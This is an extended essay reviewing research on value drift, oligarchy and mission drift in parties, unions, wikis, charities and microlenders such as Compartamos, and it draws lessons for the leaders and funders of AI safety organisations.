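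The unions, in Eggers and Hainmueller's phrase, "bought the party itself", so they had no need to pay Labour MPs individually. This did not make the MPs independent. A funder who stops the head of an AI safety organisation from taking outside money may similarly protect her from temptation but end up controlling her.

Interviews with MPs in the 1980s, which Eggers and Hainmueller cite, bear more directly on values. Only 20 per cent thought it corrupt for an MP to take a company's money for arranging dinners where its executives could meet other members. MPs with outside jobs were much more relaxed about conflicts of interest than those without. MPs who were already relaxed about such conflicts may have been more willing to take the jobs. But the offers may also have shaped their views, so that someone who at first felt uneasy about a fee came to see nothing wrong with it. That would be value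 drift, even though nobody had broken a rule. The interviews took place at one point in time, so they cannot show which came first.

Winning a close election has also brought financial gains in other countries. Kotakorpi, Poutvaara and Tervi found in *Returns to Office in National and Local Politics* that entering Finland's parliament raised a politician's earnings by about 20,000 euros a year at first, and that most of the gain came while she was in office. Szakonyi found in *Businesspeople in Elected Office* that when a company's director won a seat in a Russian regional legislature, the company's revenue rose by 60 per cent over the term and its profitability by 15 per cent.

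### Mayors who could run again

The comparisons so far are between people who won office and people who lost. Brazil's term limits let researchers compare office-holders who have different things to gain or lose. Mayors there can serve no more than two terms in a row, so only those in their first term have to think about re-election.

Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, combined this rule with a federal programme that audited the accounts of towns chosen by lottery. Because of the lottery, mayors could not arrange to avoid the auditors, and the auditors were not simply following up rumours. Abuses in Brazilian towns can be quite open. Bastos describes a mayor who put up a public building on his own land and leased the land to the town.

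In similar towns, first-term mayors, who could run again, misappropriated 27 per cent less money than second-term mayors, who could not. The difference was larger where the courts were less likely to punish corruption, which suggests that the prospect of an election matters most when little else restrains a mayor.

This comparison does not rely on close elections, and second-term mayors differ from first-term mayors in other ways. They have won twice, so they may be more skilled politicians. They have also had four more years in office to be corrupted, as Acton would expect, or to learn how to steal. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and with first-term mayors who already had political experience. The difference remained, so incentives are the best explanation for at least part of it.

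Even so, mayors who hoped for another term took nearly three-quarters as much as those who did not. Re-election is a partial check, and it protects only the people who vote. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* reports an experiment in which groups elected representatives to play for them in a game where each group did better if the others did the contributing. The representatives whom voters re-elected after the first game had contributed less than those they voted out. The samples were tiny, and after a second game there was only a tendency in the same direction. But the result makes sense, because a representative who contributes little can leave other groups to contribute more. The staff or shareholders of an AI company might likewise keep a leader who serves them well but leaves outsiders to bear the risks.

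### Measuring goals as well as money

Unlike laboratory games, these studies can show what people do after years in a job they badly want to keep. But they mostly measure money, which is a poor guide to what somebody wants. An Indian minister who takes bribes may still be trying to build the hospitals she promised. If an honest MP stopped caring about the cause that brought her into politics, the size of her estate wouldn't reveal it. For people who seek influence in order to make AI safe, that loss of commitment is more worrying than bribery.

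Researchers could also compare narrow winners and losers to study whether holding office changes politicians' goals. Before an election, they could ask candidates what they most want to achieve and have them make choices that require giving something up, such as dividing a real donation between that cause and their own party. They could repeat the exercise with the narrow winners and losers five years later, and again after the winners had left office, to see whether any difference lasted.

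To separate value drift from learning, researchers could ask each candidate beforehand which changes of mind she would welcome and which she would consider a failure. Voters fill few of the posts that matter in AI safety, but employers and grantmakers also make close choices. A foundation struggling to choose between two people for a powerful job could ask both these questions before deciding, and ask the runner-up again whenever it asked the person it hired.

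## How a party's leaders came to rule it: Michels and the German Social Democrats

An organisation can drift from its purpose even if none of its leaders takes a bribe. The sociologist Robert Michels thought this had happened to the Social Democratic Party of Germany (SPD), the largest and richest socialist party in the world before the First World War. The party stood for equality and tried to run itself that way. In principle, members elected every official and could dismiss any of them.

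According to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024), Michels belonged to the SPD from 1902 to 1907. He ran for parliament in a rural district and won 8.5 per cent of the vote. In his book *Political Parties* (1911), he argued that a few leaders ruled the SPD, much as in the conservative parties it opposed. The SPD made a good test because its members believed in equality. If they could not avoid rule by a few, less idealistic organisations probably could not either.

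### From delegation to oligarchy

Oligarchy means rule by a few. *Oligarchy*, a selection of passages from Michels's book, explains how a chain of causes could produce it without anyone intending it.

The process begins with size, because ten thousand people cannot meet for every decision and so have to delegate. Early labour organisations kept their delegates under tight control. Some English unions chose them in rotation or by lot, and the representative of an Italian farm workers' league could not open wage talks without written authority signed by every member. These methods fell out of use as the delegates' work came to require more knowledge and skill.

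Unions began to test would-be secretaries on law and letter-writing, and in 1906 the SPD opened a school for officials in Berlin. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 already worked for the labour movement, 49 found such work as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual labour. Full-time officials gained advantages that members with other jobs could not match. Drochon lists three in *Robert Michels, the Iron Law of Oligarchy and Dynamic Democracy*. Officials knew more about the party's affairs, controlled its newspapers and could travel at its expense to address members, and had more practice at speaking, writing and organising. In some towns, SPD leaders took turns nominating one another as delegates to party congresses, and the members rarely objected.

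Most members were content to leave running the party to the officials. Michels estimated that between a tenth and a thirtieth of a party's voters joined it, and far fewer went to meetings. He thought most people grumbled now and then but were "really delighted" when somebody else did the work. Members also felt grateful to veteran leaders and feared losing them, so a leader could often win an argument by threatening to resign. In 1906, 24 of the 27 socialists in Italy's lower house gave up their seats over a disagreement with ordinary members about a general strike, and voters re-elected all but three of them.

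Meanwhile, the officials came to depend on the party. A factory worker who became a party secretary gained a salary and higher social standing, and would probably lose both if he lost the post. Michels also thought that a delegate who had served for some time "ends by regarding that office as his own property."

This attachment made the party cautious. Germany's anti-socialist laws had endangered it once, and officials who earned their living from the party did not want to risk it again for a revolution. The party had been a means to socialism, but protecting it became an end in itself. Sociologists call this goal displacement. Michels later used this change to explain why Europe's socialist parties did not oppose the First World War. Drochon stresses that Michels thought the leaders had the best intentions.

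| What happens | Why it happens | Structure or psychology |
|---|---|---|
| Members delegate decisions | Thousands of people cannot decide everything together | Structure |
| Officials gain skill, information and control of communication | They work full-time and run the newspapers | Structure |
| Members defer to officials | They are busy, grateful and used to following | Mostly psychology |
| Officials come to value the organisation and their place in it | It gives them an income, status and pride | Psychology and incentives |
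| The party's aims soften | Radical action could destroy the organisation | Mostly a result of the officials' new priorities |

Michels thought the explanation was partly psychological, but he gave more weight to what he called the "tactical and technical necessities" of running an organisation. His summary, "Who says organization, says oligarchy", became known as the iron law of oligarchy. In the German original, he claimed only that organisation brings a tendency to oligarchy.

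If Michels was right, a few people can come to rule an organisation without power corrupting any of them. In his account, leaders change only late in the process, and even then incentives might explain their behaviour. An official with a family to support may oppose a dangerous strike even if he still believes in revolution as firmly as ever. Michels also described a kind of selection, in which secure and influential posts drew talented members into the party's service and left the opposition short of leaders.

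### Whether the members wanted a revolution

The sociologist Max Weber, Michels's mentor, read an advance copy of the book and sent him objections in December 1910. Drochon thinks Weber's letter still contains most of the criticisms people make today. Michels assumed that workers wanted a revolution and that leaders who settled for better living conditions had betrayed them. But if the workers mainly wanted better conditions, as later scholars have concluded was largely the case, the leaders were doing what their members wished. Weber also pointed out that leaders can be more revolutionary than their followers, as the Jacobins were in France. And he thought power ran in both directions. For example, a shoemaker has knowledge that his customers lack, but he depends on them to pay him.

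Michels may have overestimated how docile party members were. He had been active in Marburg, where the local party was small and had few industrial workers. It included many printers, who tended to defer to university-educated men like him. Workers in the big cities were more defiant.

Michels also thought that in a true democracy the people would rule directly, so he counted any division between leaders and followers as a failure. Every large organisation fails by that standard, which makes the iron law true almost by definition. It is more informative to ask how easily members can remove their leaders and change what the organisation does.

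Growth can make an organisation more democratic if a few people controlled it from the start. In 1864, a member of the General Association of German Workers, an early socialist organisation, proposed changing its rules. Its president, Ferdinand Lassalle, threatened to resign, and the association expelled the member. That member might have had a better chance in a larger organisation with salaried officials and regular procedures. Many advocacy groups begin with a founder and a donor, so they too have little internal democracy to lose.

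### Staying in charge and changing course

The iron law claims that a few people come to rule and are hard to remove, and that their goals then diverge from those of the members. Michels had good evidence that SPD leaders were hard to remove, but much weaker evidence that they had abandoned their members' goals.

Suppose the same five people have run a tenants' union unopposed for 15 years. If the tenants want repairs and the leaders keep winning them, the two groups still share a goal. A researcher who thinks their goals have diverged needs to find out what each group wants. If she also thinks power changed the leaders, she needs to know what the leaders wanted at the start, because the members' goals may have changed instead. A union that grows from 50 tenants to 5,000 will probably attract people with new priorities.

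DiSalvo (2014), writing for the Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, argues that union leaders have good reason to keep most members satisfied but also to avoid real debate and contested elections. If he is right, leaders can make themselves very hard to remove while giving members much of what they want.

Entrenched leaders may also protect an organisation's original purpose. Michels reported that revolutionary socialists in Germany wanted the executive committee to keep its power so that new members with unreliable ideas could not take over. This argument suited the people already in charge, but it could be correct. An AI safety group that let every new recruit vote might drift from its mission faster than one whose founders kept control. Keeping the founders in control would help only if their aims had been good to begin with and had not changed.

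### A union with two parties

Seymour Martin Lipset came to Michels through disappointment with socialist politics. As Lipset (1988) recalled, movements that promised to reduce exploitation and extend democracy often did the opposite once they gained a significant share of power. He thought Michels had the best explanation. But the International Typographical Union, a large union of North American printers, did not fit that explanation, because it had two lasting internal parties that competed for office. Lipset wrote a student paper about the union in 1943, and in 1956 he, Martin Trow and James Coleman published *Union Democracy*, which became the best-known challenge to the iron law.

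They surveyed 434 ordinary members in New York and interviewed workplace representatives and the leaders of both parties. They sampled whole printing shops rather than individual printers, which let them compare men with similar backgrounds who worked in large and small shops. These men behaved differently in different shops, so a member's part in union politics depended on where he worked as well as on what kind of person he was.

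Several conditions helped keep the two parties alive. Local unions had founded the organisation and valued their independence, so the central officers did not control everything. Each party was ready to expose the other's misconduct, which gave members a source of information that the officers could not suppress. Members came from similar backgrounds and had a strong culture of taking part in union affairs. The union's structure and laws also gave them fairly equal access to the means of political competition. Printing was a respected trade, so an officer who lost an election probably had less to fear from returning to it than an SPD official had from returning to the factory.

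These conditions were unusual, and it is hard to tell which mattered most. AcaWiki's summary of *Union democracy* notes that Lipset, Trow and Coleman credited a combination of causes and mostly examined relationships between two factors at a time. They therefore could not estimate how much each factor contributed, and they acknowledged that their work offered little general advice. They also largely agreed with Michels that organisations tend towards oligarchy. Their case is good evidence that the tendency can be resisted, but one union is not enough to tell how often that happens.

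Like the printers' union, the International Longshore and Warehouse Union, which represents dockworkers, was an exception. *Union democracy re-examined* (Levi, Olson and colleagues, 2009) found that its strong leadership in strikes and negotiations went together with an informed, active membership, and that each supported the other. Socialists in Michels's time defended central control by arguing that a movement engaged in a struggle could not be very democratic, and the dockworkers' union is a counterexample.

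There is also evidence that an organisation can become more radical again if its aims soften as it ages. Kim Voss and Rachel Sherman found in *Breaking the Iron Law of Oligarchy* (2000) that some established American unions had changed radically in line with their members' wishes.

### Administrators on 683 wikis

Michels relied on examples, and Lipset and his co-authors studied a single union. Shaw and Hill, in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), tested the iron law on hundreds of wikis (websites that volunteers write together) hosted by the company Wikia. Many were about video games, films or television programmes. Some volunteers are administrators, who can delete pages, lock them against changes and block other users. A wiki can have any number of administrators at no material cost, so its founders have no practical need to keep the group small.

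Shaw and Hill began with 76,473 wikis and took the 1 per cent with the most contributors. After removing those with faulty records, they had 683, with a median of 218 contributors and seven administrators. They then followed each wiki week by week from its creation until April 2010, and tested three predictions about what happens as a wiki attracts more contributors:

- It becomes less likely to appoint new administrators.
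- Existing administrators do more of the editing on pages about rules and policy.
- Administrators undo more edits by experienced contributors.

The first two predictions concern who rules, and the last is meant to test for diverging goals. Shaw and Hill reasoned that an administrator who undoes a good-faith edit disagrees with the editor about what the wiki should contain. To exclude spam and vandalism, they counted only edits by people who had made at least five edits that nobody undid and had no more than a quarter of their edits undone.

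All three predictions were correct, but the effects differed in size. Shaw and Hill's coefficients imply that if a wiki grew from 100 contributors to 1,000 while its age, weekly activity and other measured features stayed the same, the odds of its appointing a new administrator in a given week would fall by about 38 per cent. Administrators would make only about 6 per cent more edits to policy pages, and they would undo about 11 per cent more edits by experienced contributors.

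Shaw and Hill's coefficients for the last two effects are 0.025 and 0.045. Because they used logarithms on both sides of the equation, a 1 per cent increase in contributors went with increases of about 0.025 and 0.045 per cent, not the 3 and 5 per cent they reported. Elsewhere in the paper they acknowledged that both effects were "effectively flat" over much of the range of wiki sizes. They added that even small effects might matter, because a single undone edit can discourage a volunteer.

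The study is therefore fairly good evidence that early leaders keep formal authority to themselves as a wiki grows, but weak evidence that their goals diverge from everyone else's. An administrator may undo an edit because it gets a character's name wrong, although she and the contributor both want an accurate wiki. Even a disagreement about what the wiki should cover would not show whose goals had changed. If a wiki about a novel becomes popular after a film adaptation, newcomers may want to write about the actors while the founders still want to write about the book.

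The example Shaw and Hill chose to illustrate their results also fits one of the two claims but not the other. Seattle Wiki, a guide to the city, steadily gained contributors but appointed no new administrators after late 2005. Its administrators kept undoing edits by experienced users, but less often over time.

Research on other online projects is mixed. Konieczny studied decision-making on Wikipedia and found many factors that prevent or slow the growth of oligarchy. Bradi Heaberlin and Simon DeDeo (2016) later examined more than a decade of data on Wikipedia's norms and concluded that their development was consistent with the iron law. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) describes the question as unsettled for open-source software.

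### A movement that depends on a few donors

The SPD was funded by its members' subscriptions, and the printers could vote their officers out. An AI safety group might instead have 20,000 supporters on its mailing list but get 80 per cent of its money from two donors. Its supporters could not remove the director, but the donors could by ending their grants, and this may restrain her more effectively than party members restrained the SPD's leaders. But nobody could vote the donors out. If they made the same mistakes as the director, or if their own aims changed, no one else would have the power to correct the group.

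A movement made up of many separate groups partly resembles the printers' independent local unions, because rival groups can criticise each other and offer supporters an alternative. But if the groups all depend on the same two donors, a director who exposes misconduct at another group may put her own budget at risk. The printers' parties had no common funder, so they could attack each other without that risk.

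Such a movement would have some advantages over the SPD. In the 1915 English edition of his book, Michels named education and competition between parties as two forces that could limit oligarchy. By the 1925 edition he had dropped them and become a supporter of Mussolini. AI safety advocates tend to be highly educated, and they can publish criticism online without permission from an official newspaper. Those with technical skills can usually find other well-paid work, so they can afford to object or step down, as the printers could. A grantmaker whose experience and contacts are all within the movement would find it harder to leave.

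The ease of leaving can also protect a leader. Shaw and Hill cite earlier research suggesting that voluntary associations tend to be less democratic when members can easily leave. If staff who object to a director's plans take other jobs, she will be left with those who agree with her. Donors could counter this by promising an independent critic several years of funding and having someone outside the movement choose the critic. The critic could then criticize the director or the donors without losing the funding.

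## When a charity outlives or outgrows its purpose: the March of Dimes and microfinance

The SPD's officials depended on the party for their living, but goal displacement can also happen when nobody fears for their salary. In a passage that Rogers State University reproduces, the sociologist Robert Merton explained that officials first follow rules because the rules serve a purpose, and later treat following them as the purpose. For example, a food bank clerk might start asking for proof of address so that nobody collects twice, and end up turning away a hungry man who has no address.

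Mission drift is broader, because an organisation can also leave its stated purpose deliberately. According to MicroCapital's summary of a 2019 paper by Mersland, Nyarko and Szafarz, researchers use the term both for an organisation that gradually loses interest in its original mission and for one whose actions don't match its published mission. A lender that advertises help for the destitute but has always served shopkeepers has drifted only in the second sense. Growth and power cannot have caused that drift, because the lender never did what it advertised.

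People also use the word "drift" for outcomes that deserve different judgements. Suppose a charity gives glasses to poor schoolchildren. It might reach every child who needs them and then switch to hearing tests, taking up a new goal after achieving the first. It might stop criticising the education ministry because the ministry could close it down, softening its goal to survive. Or it might start selling fashionable frames, come to depend on the income and open its new branches in richer districts to serve paying customers. Only the switch to hearing tests leaves no poor child worse off. Staying silent about the ministry may be a sensible compromise, since the charity couldn't help anyone if it were closed, but selling fashionable frames could make the charity look increasingly successful while poor children went without glasses.

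### The March of Dimes after the vaccine

Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. It later took the name of its fundraising campaign, the March of Dimes. The foundation recruited thousands of volunteers and helped pay for the development of Jonas Salk's vaccine. On 12 April 1955 its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that the vaccine worked.

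The foundation now had a fundraising organisation and much less need for it. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, studied its volunteers in his book *The Volunteers* (1957). e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* describes the problem as what happens to volunteers' energy and devotion once they have finished the job. That probably depends on why they joined. Someone who wanted to end polio has little reason to stay, but someone who enjoyed working with her neighbours for children's health could easily start working against another disease.

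O'Connor decided to keep the foundation going. In an oral history at Columbia University, the health campaigner Mary Lasker recalled that in 1955 he had called mental health the greatest single problem facing Americans and said the foundation was considering it. She urged him to choose it, but he chose arthritis and birth defects, which she thought a great shame. She said she didn't know what had changed his mind. The foundation kept polio among its causes at first. A fundraising sign in a photograph reproduced by VCU Libraries lists "birth defects, arthritis, and polio". Today the organisation works for the health of mothers and their children.

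O'Connor may have thought that the foundation could make faster progress on birth defects than on mental illness, or that donors who had given dimes for paralysed children would give again for other sick children. The second reason would serve the organisation's survival as well as the public. He had been president since 1938, so a change of leader cannot explain the change of goal. In Time's *Medicine*, he described the new plans as "many years in the making." That could mean he had always hoped to do more than defeat polio, or that he had long intended to keep the foundation going whatever happened.

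The change was probably not a failure, because the foundation had largely achieved its original goal, and its founders would hardly have objected in 1938 to the idea of fighting another childhood disease after polio. The best argument for closing the foundation is that donors could then have reconsidered which cause most needed their money. But a new charity would have needed years to recruit the volunteers the foundation already had.

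The vaccine did not help people already disabled by polio. In *An Editorial* (1959), polio survivors writing in the Toomey Gazette responded to the foundation's new policy. They were grateful for its help, which had been "staggering" in financial terms, but many still needed money while they worked towards supporting themselves and their attendants. An organisation can therefore complete the best-known part of its mission and move on before completing the rest.

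### Local allies in the Tennessee Valley

Organisations may also soften their goals to win over people who could block them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), created by the United States government in 1933, built dams, generated electricity and tried to develop a poor region of the South. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick argued that it gained local support by letting agricultural colleges and their allies in the main farmers' organisation run much of its farm programme. These partners mostly served better-off farmers, and the programme increasingly did too. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing potential opponents into an organisation's decisions so that they do not threaten it. The TVA kept its dams and power stations, so its leaders may have thought the compromise worthwhile. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis published by SUNY Press,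 puts more emphasis on political conflict and "ruthless domination". An AI safety group that needs a large company's cooperation could similarly give the company a say in the group's safety standards, and end up with standards that the company can easily meet.

### How Compartamos became a bank

Microfinance provides very small loans and other financial services to poor people, whom most banks turn away. Its best-known pioneer is Muhammad Yunus, who founded Grameen Bank in Bangladesh and won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2006. The Mexican lender Compartamos, whose name means "let's share", began as a non-profit in 1990. According to The New York Times' *Microfinance's Success Sets Off a Debate in Mexico*, a Catholic social action group started it, inspired by a visit from Mother Teresa. It lent mainly to poor rural women, who borrowed in groups and guaranteed one another's loans.

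The most detailed account of Compartamos's early years comes from CGAP (2007), a microfinance policy group based at the World Bank. CGAP had given Compartamos $2 million in 1996, so it was partly judging its own work. In 1995, when Mexico's currency collapsed and prices soared, Compartamos raised its interest rate above 100 per cent a year to cover its costs. Once inflation had fallen, its leaders discussed lowering the rate but decided to keep it high. They had little direct competition and could charge what they liked. They wanted to use the profits to expand and reach a million poor women as quickly as possible.

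In 2000, the non-profit and other investors formed a for-profit company to take over the lending, much as the non-profit OpenAI created a company in 2019. Average annual growth in the number of borrowers rose from 24 per cent to 46 per cent. Compartamos had about 60,000 borrowers in 2000 and 616,000 by the end of 2006, the year it became a bank.

In 2005, Compartamos took in about $88 for every $100 it had on loan. Running costs used up $36, interest on its own debts $14, tax $11 and bad loans $3, which left $24 in profit. Borrowers also paid sales tax on the interest, so a loan cost them more than 100 per cent a year. The median microlender worldwide charged about 31 per cent, but Compartamos made unusually small loans, and a loan officer's visit costs much the same whether she lends $100 or $1,000. CGAP calculated that accepting the 15 per cent return on equity normal for Mexican banks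 would have lowered Compartamos's interest rate before sales tax only from 86 to 68 per cent.

On 20 April 2007, the owners sold 30 per cent of the shares to the public for about $450 million. They had originally paid about $6 million for the whole company, which was now worth more than $1.5 billion, or 250 times as much. Money that doubles every year for eight years grows 256-fold, so their investment had roughly doubled every year. These were the sellers:

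| Seller | Share of the company before the sale | Approximate proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| The original Compartamos non-profit | 39.2% | Over $100 million |
| ACCION, an American non-profit that supports microlenders | 18.1% | $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank | 10.6% | $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | Over $150 million |

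Most of the money therefore went to organisations with a public purpose. The original non-profit planned to spend its proceeds on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. But the company sold no new shares, so none of the money paid for new loans.

### The dispute over high interest rates

Yunus thought Compartamos had become the kind of moneylender that microfinance was supposed to replace. The World Bank's *Muhammad Yunus challenges Compartamos bank* quotes him as saying it was "raking in money off poor people desperate for cash." He did not accept that poor people's willingness to pay a high rate justified charging it.

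Carlos Danel and Carlos Labarthe, who ran Compartamos, replied that donors could never meet the demand for small loans but private investors could. According to the Star Tribune, the company insisted that its mission had not changed and that profit let it reach more people sooner. In *A Letter to Our Peers*, they told other microlenders that "economic value is a consequence of social value." They also argued that their success had encouraged banks and shops to start serving poor customers.

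The growth in borrowers supports their case, but it doesn't show that such high profits were necessary. CGAP wrote that investors with social aims were eager to fund well-run microlenders after 2000, and that Compartamos could probably have borrowed more or sold them new shares, though new shares would have reduced the existing owners' stakes. CGAP did not know what offers the company had received, and it accepted that the company's leaders wanted ordinary investors in order to convince Mexican financiers that microfinance was real banking. Even so, it seriously doubted that they had given borrowers' interests enough weight.

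In *To whom should we be fair?*, Ashta and Hudon (2009) similarly argued that existing borrowers had paid for benefits to shareholders and future borrowers, and that Compartamos could have met its objectives without this sacrifice. A later experiment, described by J-PAL, gives them some support. Researchers varied the interest rates Compartamos charged. Lower rates attracted and kept more clients, who also borrowed more, and Innovations for Poverty Action (2015) reported that the overall effect on net profits was positive.

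The harsher charge, that the loans preyed on borrowers, has less support. Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman (2013), in *Win Some Lose Some?*, tested what happened when Compartamos expanded into randomly chosen areas, lending at 110 per cent annual interest. After 18 to 36 months, they found "some good and little harm" on average. A loan can help a borrower and still be overpriced, so this result answers only part of Yunus's objection.

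It is hard to say that wealth corrupted the leaders, because they chose to keep interest rates high in the 1990s, when Compartamos was a non-profit and all its profits had to be used to serve poor Mexicans. CGAP thought the policy defensible then, because current borrowers were paying for future ones. After 2000, much the same policy also made private shareholders rich, including some of the managers. Their conduct stayed roughly the same while their incentives changed, so we can't tell from the interest rates whether their goals changed too. Perhaps they still cared mostly about reaching poor women. Growth may also have become a goal in itself, as Merton would predict, or they may have kept a policy they would otherwise have dropped because it was making them rich.

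Organisations with development aims held about two-thirds of the shares before the sale, and CGAP wondered why they had not pressed for lower interest rates. It also criticised itself for setting no conditions on future interest rates or profits when it made its 1996 grant. It had assumed that the first leaders' motives, or later competition, would keep both reasonable. The sale then made restraint harder, because the new shareholders had paid 27 times the company's annual profit for their shares and could earn a decent return only if profits rose considerably. Someone who funds a young AI safety organisation because she trusts its founders is making the same assumption as CGAP, and she has the most power to set conditions before she hands over the money.

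### Testing hundreds of lenders for drift

Compartamos is one unusually profitable lender. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) looked for drift among 379 lenders in 74 countries, using rating agencies' data from 1998 to 2008. Their main measure was average loan size. Poor people usually borrow small sums, so if lenders were abandoning them for richer customers, the average loan should have grown.

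The average loan was 2.2 per cent smaller in 2007 than in 1999, although average income per person in developing countries nearly doubled between 1998 and 2008. Older lenders did not make larger loans than younger ones. Mersland and Strøm also checked whether lenders were shifting their loans from groups to individuals or from the countryside to towns, and found no such trend. They concluded that the industry had not drifted from its mission.

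But one of Mersland and Strøm's measures, the share of lenders with a deliberate policy of favouring women, fell by 35 per cent between 2001 and 2007. Serving women had been a priority of microfinance almost from the beginning, so this is some evidence of drift, and Mersland and Strøm give it too little weight in their conclusion.

They also examined what makes loans grow. A $20 visit from a loan officer equals 20 per cent of a $100 loan but only 2 per cent of a $1,000 loan, so a lender with high costs has a strong reason to look for bigger borrowers. In their main analysis, a lender's average loan rose by 0.85 standard deviations when its cost per client rose by one standard deviation, and by 0.54 when its profit per client rose by the same amount. (They described these as increases of 85 and 54 per cent, but standardised figures are not percentages.) The result for cost held up in all three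 versions of the analysis, while the result for profit was statistically significant at the usual level in only one.

If they are right, inefficiency may push a lender away from the poor at least as strongly as greed. A lender that seeks more profit can avoid drifting by cutting its costs. Several earlier studies they cite also found little drift. One of these, Cull and colleagues' study of 124 lenders in 49 countries, concluded that lenders could pursue profit aggressively and still stay true to their mission.

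### Why loan size is a poor measure of poverty

Between 1999 and 2006, the average loan at Compartamos rose from $127 to $440, but this could have been because the same women were borrowing more, not because Compartamos had moved to richer clients. CGAP noted that Compartamos had previously capped first loans well below what clients wanted. When Compartamos offered a range of sizes, almost all clients immediately chose the largest. CGAP thought branch locations were a better guide to clients' poverty, and said it would hesitate to call the change mission drift without evidence that Compartamos was moving into richer neighbourhoods.

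CGAP's *What's the Impact of Loan Size in Microfinance?* explains that lenders keep a client's first few loans small to limit their risk and lend her more once she has repaid reliably, so her loans can grow even if she is no richer.

Larger loans may even pay for smaller ones. A lender with 100 poor clients who each borrow $100 might add 50 shopkeepers who each borrow $1,000, then use the profit to take on another 100 poor clients. Its average loan would rise from $100 to $280, even though it would serve twice as many poor people.

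The measure can also miss real drift. Lenders in Mersland and Strøm's sample gained clients by an average of 44 per cent a year. If new clients start with small loans, they will pull the average down, even if each year's newcomers are better off than the last. Mersland and Strøm recognised the weaknesses of averages and suggested that future researchers look at loans to new customers, or at the proportion of clients below a fixed poverty line. Armendáriz and Szafarz point out that researchers also have to start from a lender's advertised mission. A lender that promises to serve small businesses hasn't drifted just because its clients are not destitute.

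### Famous cases and the missing denominator

A critic of AI safety organisations might list ten idealistic groups that abandoned their purpose. The list would be equally alarming whether the ten came from 20 groups, meaning half had drifted, or from 2,000, meaning one in 200 had. To judge how common drift is, readers also need to know how many groups could have drifted.

Textbook writers and journalists choose cases because something interesting happened. Few people write books about a charity that sticks to its purpose, achieves it and closes. Compartamos attracted attention because its owners made a fortune, and Michels's book about the SPD became famous partly because the party had promised equality. Such histories help us understand how organisations drift, but we can't use them to estimate how often they do.

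CGAP looked at a wider group of microlenders in a 2009 report, quoted in Center for Global Development's *Reassuring CGAP Analysis of MFI Interest Rates* (2009). It concluded that a few might be charging unreasonable interest rates, but found no evidence of a widespread pattern of abuse. This finding is useful context for Compartamos, but it doesn't measure mission drift, since a lender can charge reasonable interest and still have moved to richer customers.

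To estimate a fair base rate, researchers would need:

- a list of all the organisations that started in a given field and period, including those that later closed or merged;
- a record of each one's aims from its early years;
- a definition of drift, fixed in advance, that does not count a new goal after a success as a failure;
- judges who do not know which organisations became rich or famous;
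- follow-up after the same number of years for each organisation.

Researchers would also have to compare organisations that gained money or influence with similar ones that did not. Otherwise they might blame power for changes that come as organisations age.

Mersland and Strøm's data come much closer to a base rate than a handful of case histories, but they do not provide one either. Lenders generally sought ratings to attract outside funding, so the sample may leave out those that did not need it or had no hope of getting it. Most lenders in the sample supplied only about four years of data. And if half of them had raised their average loan by 20 per cent and the other half had cut it by the same percentage, the overall average would hardly have moved, although the half that raised it might have been drifting.

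Even a reliable figure for drift among microlenders would be only a rough guide to AI safety groups, which mostly depend on donors and have no loan book for outsiders to inspect. The famous cases probably make drift look more common than it is, because organisations that stay faithful to their purpose attract less attention. But they could also make it look rarer, because an advocacy group that slowly stops criticising its funders may go unnoticed.

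## Effective altruists and the plan to gain power first

Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can, using evidence and reasoning. It has supplied much of the money and many of the people in AI safety. Unlike most charities, it has tried to count how many of its members lose their commitment.

Some effective altruists want to gain money and powerful positions now so they can use them at a critical moment later. For example, an official might spend 15 years rising through a ministry so that she is in the room when her government decides whether to stop a dangerous AI system.

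Sjir Hoeijmakers, a researcher at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, set out the financial case for waiting in *The case for investing to give later* (2020). Money that grows by 7 per cent a year after inflation doubles in about ten years, and in the meantime researchers may find better uses for it. A donor who waits by mistake can still give after losing a little time, but she cannot recover money she has already given.

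The case for gaining power first is stronger for position than for money, because nobody can buy a senior post quickly. One reader of Hoeijmakers's post remarked that it would help if key politicians cared about the distant future, but that there was no obvious way to achieve this with money. Trust and contacts take years to build, so an advocate who starts only when the crisis comes will be too late.

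Hoeijmakers also estimated that waiting one year would multiply a donor's impact by about 1.01, and that waiting ten years would multiply it by far more than 10. The ten-year figure isn't credible. It ranged from 13 to 13,000 when he reran his model, and a commenter pointed out that the high results came from scenarios in which the movement's funds grew explosively while each extra dollar stayed as useful as before.

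### An argument that anyone could use

Vitalik Buterin rejects the power-first plan in *Galaxy brain resistance* (2025). The title is his term for how hard it is to abuse a style of argument to justify a decision already made. In his example, a politician who already hates an ethnic minority wants to remove it, and justifies this by arguing that half a percentage point of extra growth would make the country 12 times richer in 500 years. Buterin thinks that caring about the long term is essential, but that long-term arguments are especially easy to abuse because almost any action can be presented as leading to a good outcome.

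Buterin has two objections to the plan to gain power first. The first is that an altruist and an egotist behave alike until the critical moment. Both raise money, seek promotion and make powerful friends, and both can say they will do good later. The second is that the altruist's values may drift before that moment arrives.

Because of this likeness between altruist and egotist, other people need more than the altruist's word, as Ngo also argued. But the likeness does not show that the plan would fail for a real altruist. Honest borrowers repay their loans, even though swindlers make the same promise.

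Before she gains power, an altruist can also give up money that an egotist would want to keep. She can give away half her salary every year, or put her savings into a donor-advised fund, an account from which money can go only to charity. That would distinguish her more clearly from somebody who wants luxuries than from somebody who wants influence. She would still advise the fund on which charities to support, so their directors would have reason to please her.

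Buterin makes a similar objection to people who join AI companies to improve them from within. Somebody who wants the salary or the prestige can give the same reason, and hardly any outcome would prove her wrong. If the company launches something reckless, she can say that it would have been worse without her, or that somebody else would have taken the job. Buterin answers such arguments by saying that a few people and businesses make much of the progress in AI, so the field would slow down appreciably if one of them stopped. This answer works better against a company than against an engineer, because the company can probably replace the engineer.

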